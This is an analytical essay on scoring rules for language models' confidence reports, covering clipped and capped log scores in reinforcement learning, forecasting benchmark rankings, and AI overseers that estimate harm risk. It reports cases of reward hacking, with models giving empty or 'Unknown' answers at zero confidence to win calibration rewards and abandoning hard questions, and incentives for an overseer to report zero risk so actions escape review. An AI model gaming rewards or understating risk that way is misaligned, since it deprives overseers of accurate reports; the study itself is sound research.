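A language model usually writes its confidence as text, such as "95%". In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm doesn't differentiate the scoring rule, so the model can still learn to leave a flat region of the rule if it sometimes reports a probability outside that region.

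Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes report i, sᵢ the expected score of that report, and s̄ the model's average expected score. If each report has its own adjustable preference, which a softmax converts to probabilities, the slope of the average score with respect to the preference for report i is

πᵢ(sᵢ − s̄).

Suppose the model writes "100%" 99 times out of 100 and "95%" once, when the true rate is 95%. With reports clipped at 99.9%, the expected score is −0.346 for "100%" and −0.199 for "95%", so training makes "95%" more likely. The push toward "95%" is proportional to πᵢ, the probability that the model writes it, so there is no push if the model never does. A group of 32 responses has a 27% chance of including at least one "95%". If the model writes "95%" only once in a thousand responses, that chance falls to 3%.

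Sampling can also lead a model to a dishonest report. Under a capped log score, reporting 100% can have a better expected score than the honest report, even when the reports in between score worse. A forecaster who adjusts her reports in small steps can miss this, but a language model that occasionally writes "100%" can learn to report it.

If all the reports that the model samples lie in one flat region, they all get the same score, and the model may keep reporting as it did before training.

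Training can also use the probabilities of all possible reports at once. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) compute a Brier loss for every confidence from 0 to 100 and weight each loss by the probability that the model would write that number. They prove that the weighted loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, they reduced the calibration error of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.48 to 0.04. The method removes the randomness of sampling reports, but the training update for each number is still proportional to its current probability, so a number that the model almost never writes becomes more likely only slowly.

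### A clipped log reward on an 11-point scale

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with a clipped log score on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The model answered each question and rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 meant it was certain the answer was correct. The researchers divided this number by 10, clipped the result to between 0.001 and 0.999, and rewarded the model with the log score.

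The researchers generated the answers first and trained the model only on the part of the response that stated its confidence. The model therefore could not raise its reward by changing its answers, and its accuracy stayed at 63%.

Calibration improved with training. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence, fell from 0.346 to 0.023. The model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The chance that a random right answer received a higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, rose from 59% to 86%. The model mostly reported confidences of 8 or above before training and used a wider range afterwards.

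Some of the improvement carried over to other subjects. ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions without further training, but rose slightly on a set of commonsense questions, from 0.282 to 0.293.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that clipping makes all reports within 0.001 of certainty equivalent, but argue that the effect is minor if the floor is small enough. They are right about ties, because 10 is the only point on their scale above 99.9% and 0 is the only one below 0.1%, so no two permitted reports receive the same score.

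The floor still matters, because it sets the penalty for a wrong 10. A model with belief p does better to report 10 than 9 when

p ln 0.999 + (1 − p) ln 0.001 > p ln 0.9 + (1 − p) ln 0.1.

Collecting terms gives

p/(1 − p) > ln(0.1/0.001) / ln(0.999/0.9) ≈ 44.1,

so 10 is the best report only for beliefs above about 97.8%. Under the Brier score, the nearest number is always best, so the switch from 9 to 10 comes at 95%. Capping the penalty instead of clipping the report would make almost no difference here, because the two methods differ by only 0.001 nats for a correct 10.

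| Score | 10 is the best report for beliefs above |
|---|---|
| Brier | 95% |
| Log, floor 0.01 | 96.0% |
| Log, floor 0.001 | 97.8% |
| Log, floor 0.0001 | 98.5% |
| Log, floor 0.000001 | 99.1% |

A smaller floor therefore makes this effect larger and also leads the model to understate its confidence. If an answer has a 97.5% chance of being right, the model does best by reporting 9, and a user who reads that as 90% will overestimate the risk of error by a factor of four. The rest of the scale is hardly affected. For example, the switch from 8 to 9 comes at 85.5% under the log score and 85% under the Brier score. A finer scale would also help at the top. If the model could report any whole percentage, the last switch, from 99% to 100%, would come at 99.6%.

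The formula printed in the paper doesn't match the clipping described in its text. For a wrong answer with confidence q, it gives the reward

log(min(1 − q, 1 − ε)).

When q is 100%, the formula takes the log of zero, so the penalty is still infinite. The formula limits only the reward for a wrong answer with a confidence near zero, which needed no limit. Clipping as the text describes it would also keep 1 − q from falling below ε. The researchers rescale the rewards to between −1 and 1, which would be impossible with an infinite penalty, so the training presumably followed the text.

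### When a wrong answer earns more

Developers often want to train a model both to answer well and to state its confidence. If they reward only the accuracy of the stated confidence, the model can get a perfect score by answering every question wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and continued training it on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. When they applied the reward only to the text that assessed and stated the confidence, accuracy was 62%.

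Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier loss. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

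The same is not true if the log loss replaces the Brier loss. The expected reward for an honest report is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, its expected reward for trying is −0.073. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so the model does better to give that answer whenever its chance of success is below about 64.8%.

Tan and colleagues write f for the reward for a right answer and g for the reward for a wrong one. If p is the probability of being right, the expected reward for reporting it honestly is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). The slope of this expression in p is f(p) − g(p), because the terms that come from changing the report cancel when honesty is optimal. Improving the chance of being right therefore never lowers the expected reward if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence.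 Under the log score, a right answer's loss exceeds a wrong answer's by an amount that grows without bound as the confidence approaches zero. No fixed bonus for correctness can offset that difference, which is why Damani and colleagues chose a bounded score.

They also trained a model with the log version to predict the next random draw from five options with unknown probabilities, after seeing up to five earlier draws. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the log score, it did so almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. When trained with the Brier score instead, it was right 34% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. If every set of probabilities is equally likely, even five identical draws give only a 60% chance that the sixth will match, so the invalid answer was the best strategy on every question under the log score.

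The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and model size.

### How much weight a clipped log score can have

Clipping makes the log score bounded, but this alone doesn't remove the incentive to give up. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer plus k times the clipped log score. A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one even at the lowest confidence, where the scorer counts the report as ε:

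1 + k ln ε ≥ k ln(1 − ε).

Solving for k gives

k ≤ 1 / ln((1 − ε)/ε).

With a floor of 0.001, the largest safe weight is 1/ln 999, or about 0.145. It is 0.218 with a floor of 0.01 and 0.072 with a floor of 0.000001. A weight of 1 would require a floor of about 0.27 to be safe, so the scorer would clip every report to between 27% and 73%.

With a floor of 0.001, the questions on which giving up pays depend on the weight as follows.

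| Weight k | Giving up pays when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 0.145 or less | never |
| 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 64.8% |

Slightly exceeding the safe weight therefore does little harm, since the reward favors giving up only on questions the model would almost certainly get wrong. By the same reasoning, an unclipped log score with a weight of 0.145 would favor giving up only when the chance of success is below about 0.3%. In practice, the weight matters more than whether the score is bounded.

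A low weight also weakens the incentive to report honestly, but by different amounts across the scale. A model that assigns 50% to an answer but reports 90% loses 0.074 points on average under the log score with a weight of 0.145, and 0.16 under the Brier score with a weight of 1. If it assigns 95% and reports 99.9%, it loses 0.021 under the log score and 0.002 under the Brier score, so the safe log score penalizes this exaggeration near certainty about nine times as heavily.

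Tan and colleagues tested several weights on Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small language model. They used two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and a version of HotpotQA with some of the source passages removed. The model's accuracy after training was as follows.

| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
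| Correctness only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Plus log, weight 1 | 93.9% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Plus log, weight 0.19 | 95.0% | 31.4% | 53.3% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Plus Brier, weight 2 | 95.3% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Plus Brier, weight 1 | 95.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

A bounded score can also fail, as the Brier score did with a weight of 2. At that weight, the expected reward for an honest report is p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of success, and this is negative when p is below 50%. On DeepMath, the model stopped trying to solve the problems altogether. Reducing the weight to 1 restored most of its accuracy.

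The weight of 0.19 in the table is 1/ln 202, which is just small enough for the 101 confidence levels in the experiment. The lowest level counted as about 0.5%, so the limited scale acted as a floor. If the scale had extended down to a floor of 0.001, the same weight would have been slightly too high.

The theory doesn't predict every result. On hard BigMath problems, accuracy fell by only five percentage points under the log score with a weight of 1, even though the model was right only about a third of the time and so might be expected to give up. These problems may be a mix of ones it nearly always solves and ones it nearly always fails, in which case giving up on the second kind would barely affect accuracy. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell proportionally more on the hard questions than on the easy ones, as one would expect if the model chose when to give up. In some cases it answered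 "Unknown" with zero confidence.

Developers would miss this failure if they checked only calibration, and they could miss it when checking average accuracy too if the model improves on easy questions while abandoning hard ones.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

A model can also learn to exaggerate under a strictly proper score if the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, samples a group of responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

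For a forecast of a single event, all the responses in a group face the same outcome. Suppose their reports cluster around q with a small standard deviation s. Under the Brier score, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − q)s if the event happens and 2qs if it doesn't. At a report of 90%, the second figure is nine times the first. This difference keeps a forecaster who believes the probability is 90% from reporting a higher one, because a slightly higher report would gain her a little in nine cases out of ten and lose her nine times as much in the tenth.

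Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. A report one standard deviation above the group's average now receives about +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive for every belief above 50%. The training signal then resembles the naive rule that pays a forecaster the probability she gave to what happened, and pushes the report towards 100%. The ordinary log score has the same problem, because the calculation uses only the direction in which each reward changes.

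Ye and colleagues derive a more general result for questions with several outcomes. For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation has the same local effect as replacing the belief pₖ in outcome k with a target proportional to

pₖ / (σₖ + c),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome k happens and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a model believes 80% and its reports cluster around 80%, its target under the Brier score becomes about 94%. Once its reports reach 94%, the target rises to 98.5%. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another, so it doesn't always produce overconfidence. Ye and colleagues credit Bereket and Leskovec with the earlier finding that this step can cause overconfidence in yes/no forecasts.

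This rescaling could make a capped penalty much more harmful. Suppose a model's reports all lie between 99.9% and 100%, and the floor is 0.001. If the event doesn't happen, every report gets the same penalty and the model learns nothing from the group. If the event happens, the rewards differ by at most about 0.001 nats, but dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the differences unless c is large enough. An incentive that was too small to matter could then push the model strongly towards 100%. Clipping the reports would avoid this, because they would all get the same reward whether or not the event happened.

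Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average reward of a group of G responses multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged. They therefore kept the subtraction but left out the division when they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for evidence and forecast events. The training questions came from the prediction market Polymarket, and the reward was the Brier score plus a term for following the required format.

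The strongest version of the trained model improved its Brier score, summed over all outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of forecasting questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. This improvement is not evidence about the effect of the log score's floor, because the model was trained on the Brier score and also became better at finding evidence. Ye and colleagues also compared training with and without the division, using both the Brier score and the log score with its floor. They report that the division made the probabilities worse but had little effect on how often the model's favourite outcome was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

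Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues also left out the division, so it can't explain the failures in their experiments.

### A scoring rule as feedback in the prompt

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule without training the model. The model plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions, in which it gives an answer and a confidence and then receives its score. The record of the game goes into the prompt for later questions, along with an instruction to think step by step.

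Each question in the game has four options, and the model must report a confidence, q, between 25% and 99%. The score is log₂(4q) if the answer is right and log₂(4(1 − q)/3) if it is wrong. This rule is strictly proper for beliefs within the permitted range. The game shows the model these scores multiplied by 30, so reporting 99% earns 60 points if the answer is right and loses 187 if it is wrong.

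Fang and colleagues compared this rule with a linear one that gives q − 0.25 for a right answer and −(q − 0.25) for a wrong one. They describe both as strictly proper, but the linear rule isn't proper at all. Its expected score is

p(q − 0.25) − (1 − p)(q − 0.25) = (2p − 1)(q − 0.25),

which is a straight line in q. A model that believes 60% expects 0.07 points if it is honest and 0.148 if it reports 99%. If it believes 40%, it does best to report 25%. Only at a belief of exactly 50% does honesty tie for best.

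Yet the two rules produced similar results. Across two models and two sets of questions, the log rule's average ECE was only 0.011 lower. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons of accuracy and calibration, but the average differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers can use whichever proper rule is easier to implement.

Since one of the rules was improper, the models were probably responding to the other information in the prompt. After each question, the record showed whether the answer was right, the model's accuracy and average confidence so far, and messages such as "You are currently overconfident". A model can use that information whatever the score rewards. The game also contributed fairly little. Averaged over four models and three sets of questions, ECE was 0.311 with neither the game nor the instruction to think step by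 step, 0.166 with only the instruction, and 0.130 with both.

Developers should not expect the same tolerance in training, because a model that learned to maximise the linear rule as its reward would report 99% whenever it thought its answer was more likely right than wrong.

### Separating the floor from everything else

Tan and colleagues provide some evidence that the strength of the penalty near certainty affects what a model learns, even when the honest report is always the only best one. They trained models with several strictly proper rewards that penalise overconfidence to different degrees. One of these, Overconfidence-1000, gives little weight to decisions with high thresholds. Its weight at a threshold of 95% is 0.18, compared with 2 for the Brier score.

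On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct was only slightly less overconfident after training on the Overconfidence-1000 reward than after training on correctness alone, but it was well calibrated after training on the Brier reward. The best report was the same under both calibration rewards, so the difference came from how well training reached it. Clipping reduces the weight to zero beyond the limits, which suggests that a model that already claims certainty could continue to do so under a clipped reward. The comparison is indirect, though, because Overconfidence-1000 lowers the weight over most of the scale, while a clip affects only the ends.

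These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the floor. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a floor of 0.001 throughout, Tan and colleagues changed the shape and weight of the reward, and Damani and colleagues replaced one scoring rule with another. A direct test would involve training the same model several times, changing only the floor, then repeating the runs with a capped penalty.

The effect would be easy to miss in the usual calibration measures. With a floor of 0.001 and a fine scale, a capped log score makes 100% the best report only for beliefs above 99.73%, so it distorts the report by less than 0.3 percentage points. By comparison, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an average calibration error of 21 percentage points on other types of question. A useful test would need many questions that the model almost always gets right, because distinguishing a success rate of 99% from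 one of 99.7% by two standard errors would take about 800 answers at that level of confidence.

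## How do limits change the ranking of AI forecasters?

A scoring rule should make honest reporting the best strategy, but because every forecaster on a benchmark makes errors, it also determines whose errors count as worse. Near certainty, a limit on the score can rank an overconfident model above a well-calibrated one, even if neither model's forecasts were adjusted to exploit the rule.

### Two forecasters and a thousand events

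Suppose two AI models forecast the same 1,000 events, of which 998 happen. Forecaster A always says 99.99%. Forecaster B always says 99.8%, which matches the record exactly. Their total log losses in nats are

A: 998 × 0.0001 + 2 × 9.210 ≈ 18.5,
B: 998 × 0.0020 + 2 × 6.215 ≈ 14.4.

A scores 1.9 nats better than B on the events that happen and 6.0 nats worse on the two that don't, so B ranks higher. The totals under other rules are as follows.

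| Score | A (99.99%) | B (99.8%) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, no limit | 18.52 | 14.43 | B |
| Report clipped, floor 0.001 | 14.81 | 14.43 | B |
| Report clipped, floor 0.01 | 19.24 | 19.24 | tie |
| Penalty capped, floor 0.001 | 13.92 | 14.43 | A |
| Penalty capped, floor 0.01 | 9.31 | 11.21 | A |
| Brier | 1.9996 | 1.9960 | B |

With a floor of 0.01, clipping turns both forecasts into 99%, so A and B get the same score. Capping the penalty at ln 100 instead gives them the same penalty on the two misses, and A wins because its more extreme forecasts score better on the other 998 events. A also wins with a floor of 0.001, although B's penalties never reach the corresponding cap of ln 1000. B wins only if the floor is below about 0.00077.

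Clipping keeps log loss proper, but it can still favour overconfidence when neither forecaster reports the true probability. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares forecasts that miss the true probability by equal amounts in opposite directions. Without clipping, log loss gives a better score to the forecast closer to 50%, while the Brier score rates the two equally. Suppose the true probability is 99%, one model reports 99.9% and another reports 98.1%. With a floor of 0.01, their expected losses per question are as follows.

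| Score | Says 99.9% | Says 98.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, no limit | 0.0701 | 0.0586 |
| Report clipped | 0.0560 | 0.0586 |
| Penalty capped | 0.0470 | 0.0586 |
| Brier | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Clipping moves the overconfident forecast to 99%, which happens to be correct, and leaves the cautious one unchanged. The overconfident model is therefore scored as if it had reported the correct probability.

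### When most questions are nearly settled

These cases matter more on a benchmark with many near-certain questions. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced *ForecastBench* to compare AI models with human forecasters. It takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Dominus (2026) analysed its data in *The Copier Line* and found that half of those market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

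ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, under which A and B differ by only 0.0000036 per question. In Dominus's figures, the two entrants that did best against the market, an AI system called Cassi and the median of a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), differ by 0.0047, about 1,300 times as much. The less certain questions therefore decide the ranking, and a high rank is only weak evidence that events a model rates 99.99% likely happen 99.99% of the time.

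A capped log score would give near-certain questions more weight in the ranking, but it would reward models for overstating their confidence on them. With a floor of 0.01, a model that rounds its near-certain yes/no forecasts to certainty gains at most 0.01 nats on each, or an average of 0.005 nats per question across the test if they make up half of it. This could reorder two closely matched models but would rarely lift a poor forecaster to the top.

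A designer could instead leave out the nearly settled questions, but the method of choosing them matters. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on resolved Polymarket events, giving them only the news available on each forecast date. It excludes events on which the market's average log loss was below 0.05 nats, which corresponds to a typical price of about 95% or more on the outcome that occurred.

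This filter depends on the outcome. If the market gives 97% to each of 100 events and 97 of them happen, the filter removes those 97 and may keep the three that don't. A well-calibrated model that forecast 97% for every event would then look badly overconfident. The effect on the final benchmark is probably modest, since this filter and another for uninformative price histories together reduced the evaluation set only from 423 events to 378. Filtering by the price on the day of the forecast, regardless of the outcome, would avoid the problem.

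### Wrongly recorded outcomes

The two misses in the first example might be recording errors. If all 1,000 events actually happened, A was the better forecaster, with a true lead of 1.9 nats. Unlimited log loss would still rank B first because of the two errors, while the cap of ln 100 would correctly rank A first by 1.9 nats.

Suppose a forecaster knows the answers to 1,000 questions and the benchmark records ten of them wrongly. This 1% error rate is the low end of Paleka and colleagues' range. The forecaster's total loss depends on the probabilities it reports.

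| Report | Log loss, no limit | Clipped, floor 0.01 | Capped, floor 0.01 | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 56.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 9.90 |
| 99.9% | 70.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 9.98 |
| 99.99% | 92.2 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 10.00 |
| 100% | infinite | 56.0 | 46.1 | 10.00 |

Without a limit, the best report is 99%, even though the forecaster is certain and correct. If it reports 99.99%, the ten errors account for all but 0.1 nats of its loss. Greenberg objects to unbounded scores partly because a comparison between forecasters should rest on many predictions. When one or two outliers can dominate the average, measuring anyone's skill takes far more questions.

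Clipping at 1% and 99% works well in this case because it replaces a claim of certainty with the correct forecast when the record is wrong 1% of the time. It doesn't help a forecaster who believes 99.5%, whose best report is still about 98.5%. If errors are equally likely in both directions and the scorer knows their rate, the scorer can correct the problem for all beliefs by mixing 2% of a uniform distribution into every report, just as this offsets smoothed labels.

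When a recorded outcome is wrong, the cap gives the best score to the forecaster who was right about what really happened, but it would give an identical score to someone who claimed certainty about events that really fail 1% of the time. Changing the floor can't separate recording errors from real surprises, so someone has to check the outcomes. This takes little work for forecasts near certainty, where only a few surprises need checking. Some errors are also discovered later. According to slides from ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark updates the answers to questions based on public datasets as those datasets are revised.

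### How many questions it takes

Even when every outcome is recorded correctly, most tests are too small to show which of two near-certain forecasters is better. In the first example, B beats A under unlimited log loss if at least one of the 1,000 events is a miss. If the true rate is 99.8%, there is a 14% chance of no misses, in which case A wins. If the true rate is 99.99%, there is a 10% chance of at least one miss, in which case B wins.

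When the true rate is 99.8%, B's expected lead after 1,000 questions is 4.1 nats, about the same as the standard deviation of that lead. The expected lead reaches two standard deviations after about 4,300 questions, or about 8,800 under the Brier score.

An evaluator needs thousands of questions to reliably tell a success rate of 99.9% from one of 99.99%. In 1,000 questions, she should expect one miss at 99.9% and 0.1 at 99.99%, so if she sees none, either rate is plausible. With about 6,300 questions, she could conclude that the rate is 99.99% if there are two misses or fewer and 99.9% otherwise, and she would be wrong less than 5% of the time whichever rate was true.

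Recent tests have far fewer questions at that level of confidence. The table below is based on the generous assumption that every question has a 99.9% chance of going the expected way.

| Test | Questions | Expected misses | Chance of no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, resolved market questions answered by superforecasters | 57 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Forecast-Dojo, evaluation events | 230 | 0.23 | 79% |
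| Metaculus's spring 2026 AI tournament | 297 | 0.30 | 74% |
| BTF-3, yes/no questions | 1,515 | 1.5 | 22% |
| ForecastBench, largest set of market questions for an AI entrant | 3,076 | 3.1 | 5% |

The ForecastBench figures come from Dominus, the Metaculus figure from *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the BTF-3 figure from *BTF-3*, Epoch AI's page on a benchmark of resolved questions.

Repeated forecasts of the same event don't solve the problem. Forecast-Dojo runs each model four times on each of 797 pairs of event and forecast date, which gives 3,188 forecasts per model. But these forecasts cover only 230 events, so one surprising or wrongly recorded outcome counts about 14 times on average.

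### What AI forecasting benchmarks do

The main benchmarks mostly avoid the problem of infinite penalties by using the Brier score. They differ more in how they treat missing answers.

| Benchmark | Main scores | Limit | Missing or unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Brier Index | none needed | counts as 50%; entrants must answer 95% of questions |
| Forecast-Dojo | Brier, accuracy, log score relative to the market | log penalty capped, floor 0.001 | unreadable answers count as equal odds; missing records left out |
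| FutureX, as scored for AlphaBet | accuracy, Brier | none needed | wrong for accuracy; left out of Brier |

ForecastBench has used the Brier Index as its headline number since March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

(1 − √average Brier score) × 100.

A forecaster who always reports 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. A and B would score 95.528 and 95.532. For market questions, the benchmark also subtracts the market's Brier score to adjust for difficulty, which doesn't change which probability is best for a forecaster to report.

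Kučinskas and his co-authors first called the index strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. With one question, the index rewards reports of 0% or 100%, because the square root turns the squared error into the absolute difference between report and outcome. They argue that the distortion shrinks as questions are added, and show that for ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report is very close to 70%.

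Even with 100 questions, a forecaster that is nearly certain can raise its expected index by exaggerating. Suppose it believes each of 100 independent events has a 99% chance of happening, and it gives the same report for all of them. Its expected index is 91.9 if it reports 99% and 92.3 if it reports 100%. Reporting 100% does better because there is a 37% chance that all 100 events happen, and the square root in the index magnifies small differences between low Brier scores.

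Adding uncertain questions almost removes this incentive. If the test also includes 100 coin tosses, on which the forecaster reports 50%, its best report for the near-certain events falls to about 99.02%. ForecastBench has many uncertain questions, so its index should distort honest reports very little. The index also takes the square root only after averaging, so it ranks any given set of scores in the same order as the average Brier score.

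Forecast-Dojo's prompt tells models that they will be scored with a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is proper, but the benchmark's log scores have a floor of 0.001, which caps the penalty and makes them improper. On a question with eight possible outcomes, roughly the average for the evaluation set, a model could gain at most about 0.007 nats by rounding unlikely outcomes to zero. That is small compared with the 0.048 nats between the two best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, when they used research tools without notes from earlier dates.

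The floor has more influence when models make confident mistakes. If a model gives almost no probability to the actual outcome of one event on every date and in every run, lowering the floor from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises its average loss by about 0.03 nats. If the leader made this mistake on two events and the runner-up on none, lowering the floor would be enough to swap them.

Some entrants keep their own forecasts between a minimum and a maximum. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of results from Metaculus and elsewhere, cites an autumn 2025 survey of bot makers in which this was the practice most strongly associated with better results among the winning bots, with a correlation of 0.48. Such limits would help a bot that is often too confident, since Metaculus's scores penalize confident mistakes heavily, but the correlation doesn't show that the limits caused the better results.

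### Missing answers can matter more than the floor

ForecastBench scores a missing answer as a 50% forecast, which adds 0.25 to the total Brier score. On a nearly settled question, that penalty is about 70 times the total gap between A and B over 1,000 questions. The rule doesn't reward skipping, because skipping scores the same as reporting 50%, and an honest forecast never has a worse expected score than that. Forecast-Dojo assigns equal odds to unreadable answers, which doesn't reward them either.

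Leaving missing answers out of the average rewards skipping hard questions. A model with an average Brier score of 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on an equal number of hard ones improves its overall score from 0.15 to 0.05 by answering only the easy ones. A developer can benefit from this by accident if its model tends to run out of time or space on hard questions.

How unusable forecasts are scored can also change which model ranks first. In the Forecast-Dojo evaluation without notes, GPT-5.6 Sol came first among 12 models with a Brier score of 0.554, although 4.5% of its answers were unreadable. When Ye and colleagues later used the same questions to evaluate AlphaBet, they gave each unusable forecast a Brier score of 2, the worst possible. If the failed questions had a typical number of options, applying that rule to the earlier results would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score to about 0.61 and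 move it to about fifth place. GPT-5.5, which failed on only 0.25% of questions, would take first place with about 0.57.

Giving a failed answer the worst possible score makes sense for a company that needs an answer every time, while scoring it as equal odds comes closer to measuring judgement. Forecast-Dojo's results show why it helps to report both. GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 when it could keep notes between dates, but its failure rate also fell, from 4.5% to 0.5%. On questions where it gave a usable answer both with and without notes, its score was 0.001 worse with notes.

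Formatting mistakes can also create the extreme errors that limits are meant to contain. Forecast-Dojo matches outcome names exactly, so if a model gives 100% to the correct answer but misspells it, the scorer records 0% for the correct answer. The model then gets a Brier score of 2 and the maximum log penalty, whereas the scorer would have treated a completely unreadable answer as equal odds on every outcome.

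### What a benchmark should disclose

Besides naming the rule "clipped log loss", benchmark developers should state whether they clip the reported probabilities or cap the penalty, and whether they renormalise the probabilities when there are several outcomes. They should also give the floor, the rule for missing and unreadable answers, and the number of each for every model.

It should also report how many forecasts the limit affects and how much of the total loss they account for. In the first example, a cap with a floor of 0.001 changes two of A's 1,000 scores and none of B's. Reporting only that the limit affected 0.1% of all forecasts would be misleading, because those two scores make up 13.8 of the 13.9 nats in A's capped total and decide the winner.

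The average loss alone doesn't show how many forecasts received the maximum penalty. In Forecast-Dojo, training a small model on records of a larger one's forecasting lowered the small model's log loss from 2.74 to 1.89 nats. With a maximum penalty of 6.9 nats, a loss of 2.74 is compatible with anywhere from none to about 40% of the forecasts being at the limit.

A benchmark should show the ranking under several floors, such as 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and under the Brier score. If the order changes, it should also show which events caused the change and whether anyone has checked their outcomes. Publishing the individual forecasts lets other people repeat the analysis. ForecastBench publishes them, which let Dominus recompute the scores from 423,396 forecasts.

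## What follows for AI overseers and for schemes that pay for honest reports?

An AI overseer is a model that estimates the probability that an answer is wrong or an action is harmful, so that people can decide which cases to check. Most of the actions it evaluates may be safe, while the rare exceptions can do serious harm. The decisions then depend on differences between very small probabilities, which limits on a score distort most.

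### When a missed incident costs 10,000 reviews

Suppose a human review costs 1 unit and always catches the problem, while a missed incident costs 10,000 units. Releasing an action without review when it has probability q of harm costs 10,000q units on average, so review has the lower expected cost whenever q is above 0.0001 (0.01%).

If the scorer clips log loss at 0.001, every report from zero to 0.1% gets the same score. An overseer that estimates the risk at 0.05% gains nothing by reporting 0.05% instead of zero. If it reports zero, the operator releases the action, with an expected loss of 5 units instead of 1.

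Capping the penalty at the same floor gives the overseer a positive reason to report zero. It gets its best expected score by reporting zero whenever it believes the probability is below about 0.27%, which is 27 times the threshold for a review.

| Chance of harm | Cheaper choice | Best report, clipped | Best report, capped | Extra cost of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | release | anything up to 0.1% | 0 | none |
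| 0.05% | review | anything up to 0.1% | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2% | review | 0.2% | 0 | 19 |
| 0.5% | review | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49 |

An operator who knows about the clipping can treat all reports below 0.1% as one group, but then has to release or review every action in that group. For example, if 990,000 actions each have a 0.001% chance of harm and 10,000 each have a 0.05% chance, releasing them all costs 149,000 units on average. If the overseer told the two kinds apart, the operator could review only the riskier 10,000 and reduce the average cost to 109,000 units.

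A clipping floor has to be below 0.0001 for honest reporting to be the single best strategy at the review threshold. A cap has to be at least 10.2 nats, which corresponds to a floor of about 0.00004. Even then, an operator would need about 30,000 actions without an incident to be 95% confident that their risk was below 0.01%.

Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent takes 50 actions and each has an independent 0.2% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 9.5%. An overseer that estimates the risk of each action separately, and is scored under the capped rule, gets its best expected score by reporting zero all 50 times.

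These are calculated incentives. A trained overseer that adjusts its reports in small steps could still settle at the honest 0.2%.

### How researchers score AI judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* deals with judges that compare two answers and pick the better one. The experiments used four benchmarks on which the right choice was known. For each pair of answers, a program weighted each judge's vote by that judge's past accuracy and combined the votes into a probability. It then recalibrated the probabilities using half of the pairs and tested them on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits.

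Keeping all the judges gave a lower average log loss than keeping only the five most accurate.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Loss, all judges | Loss, best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
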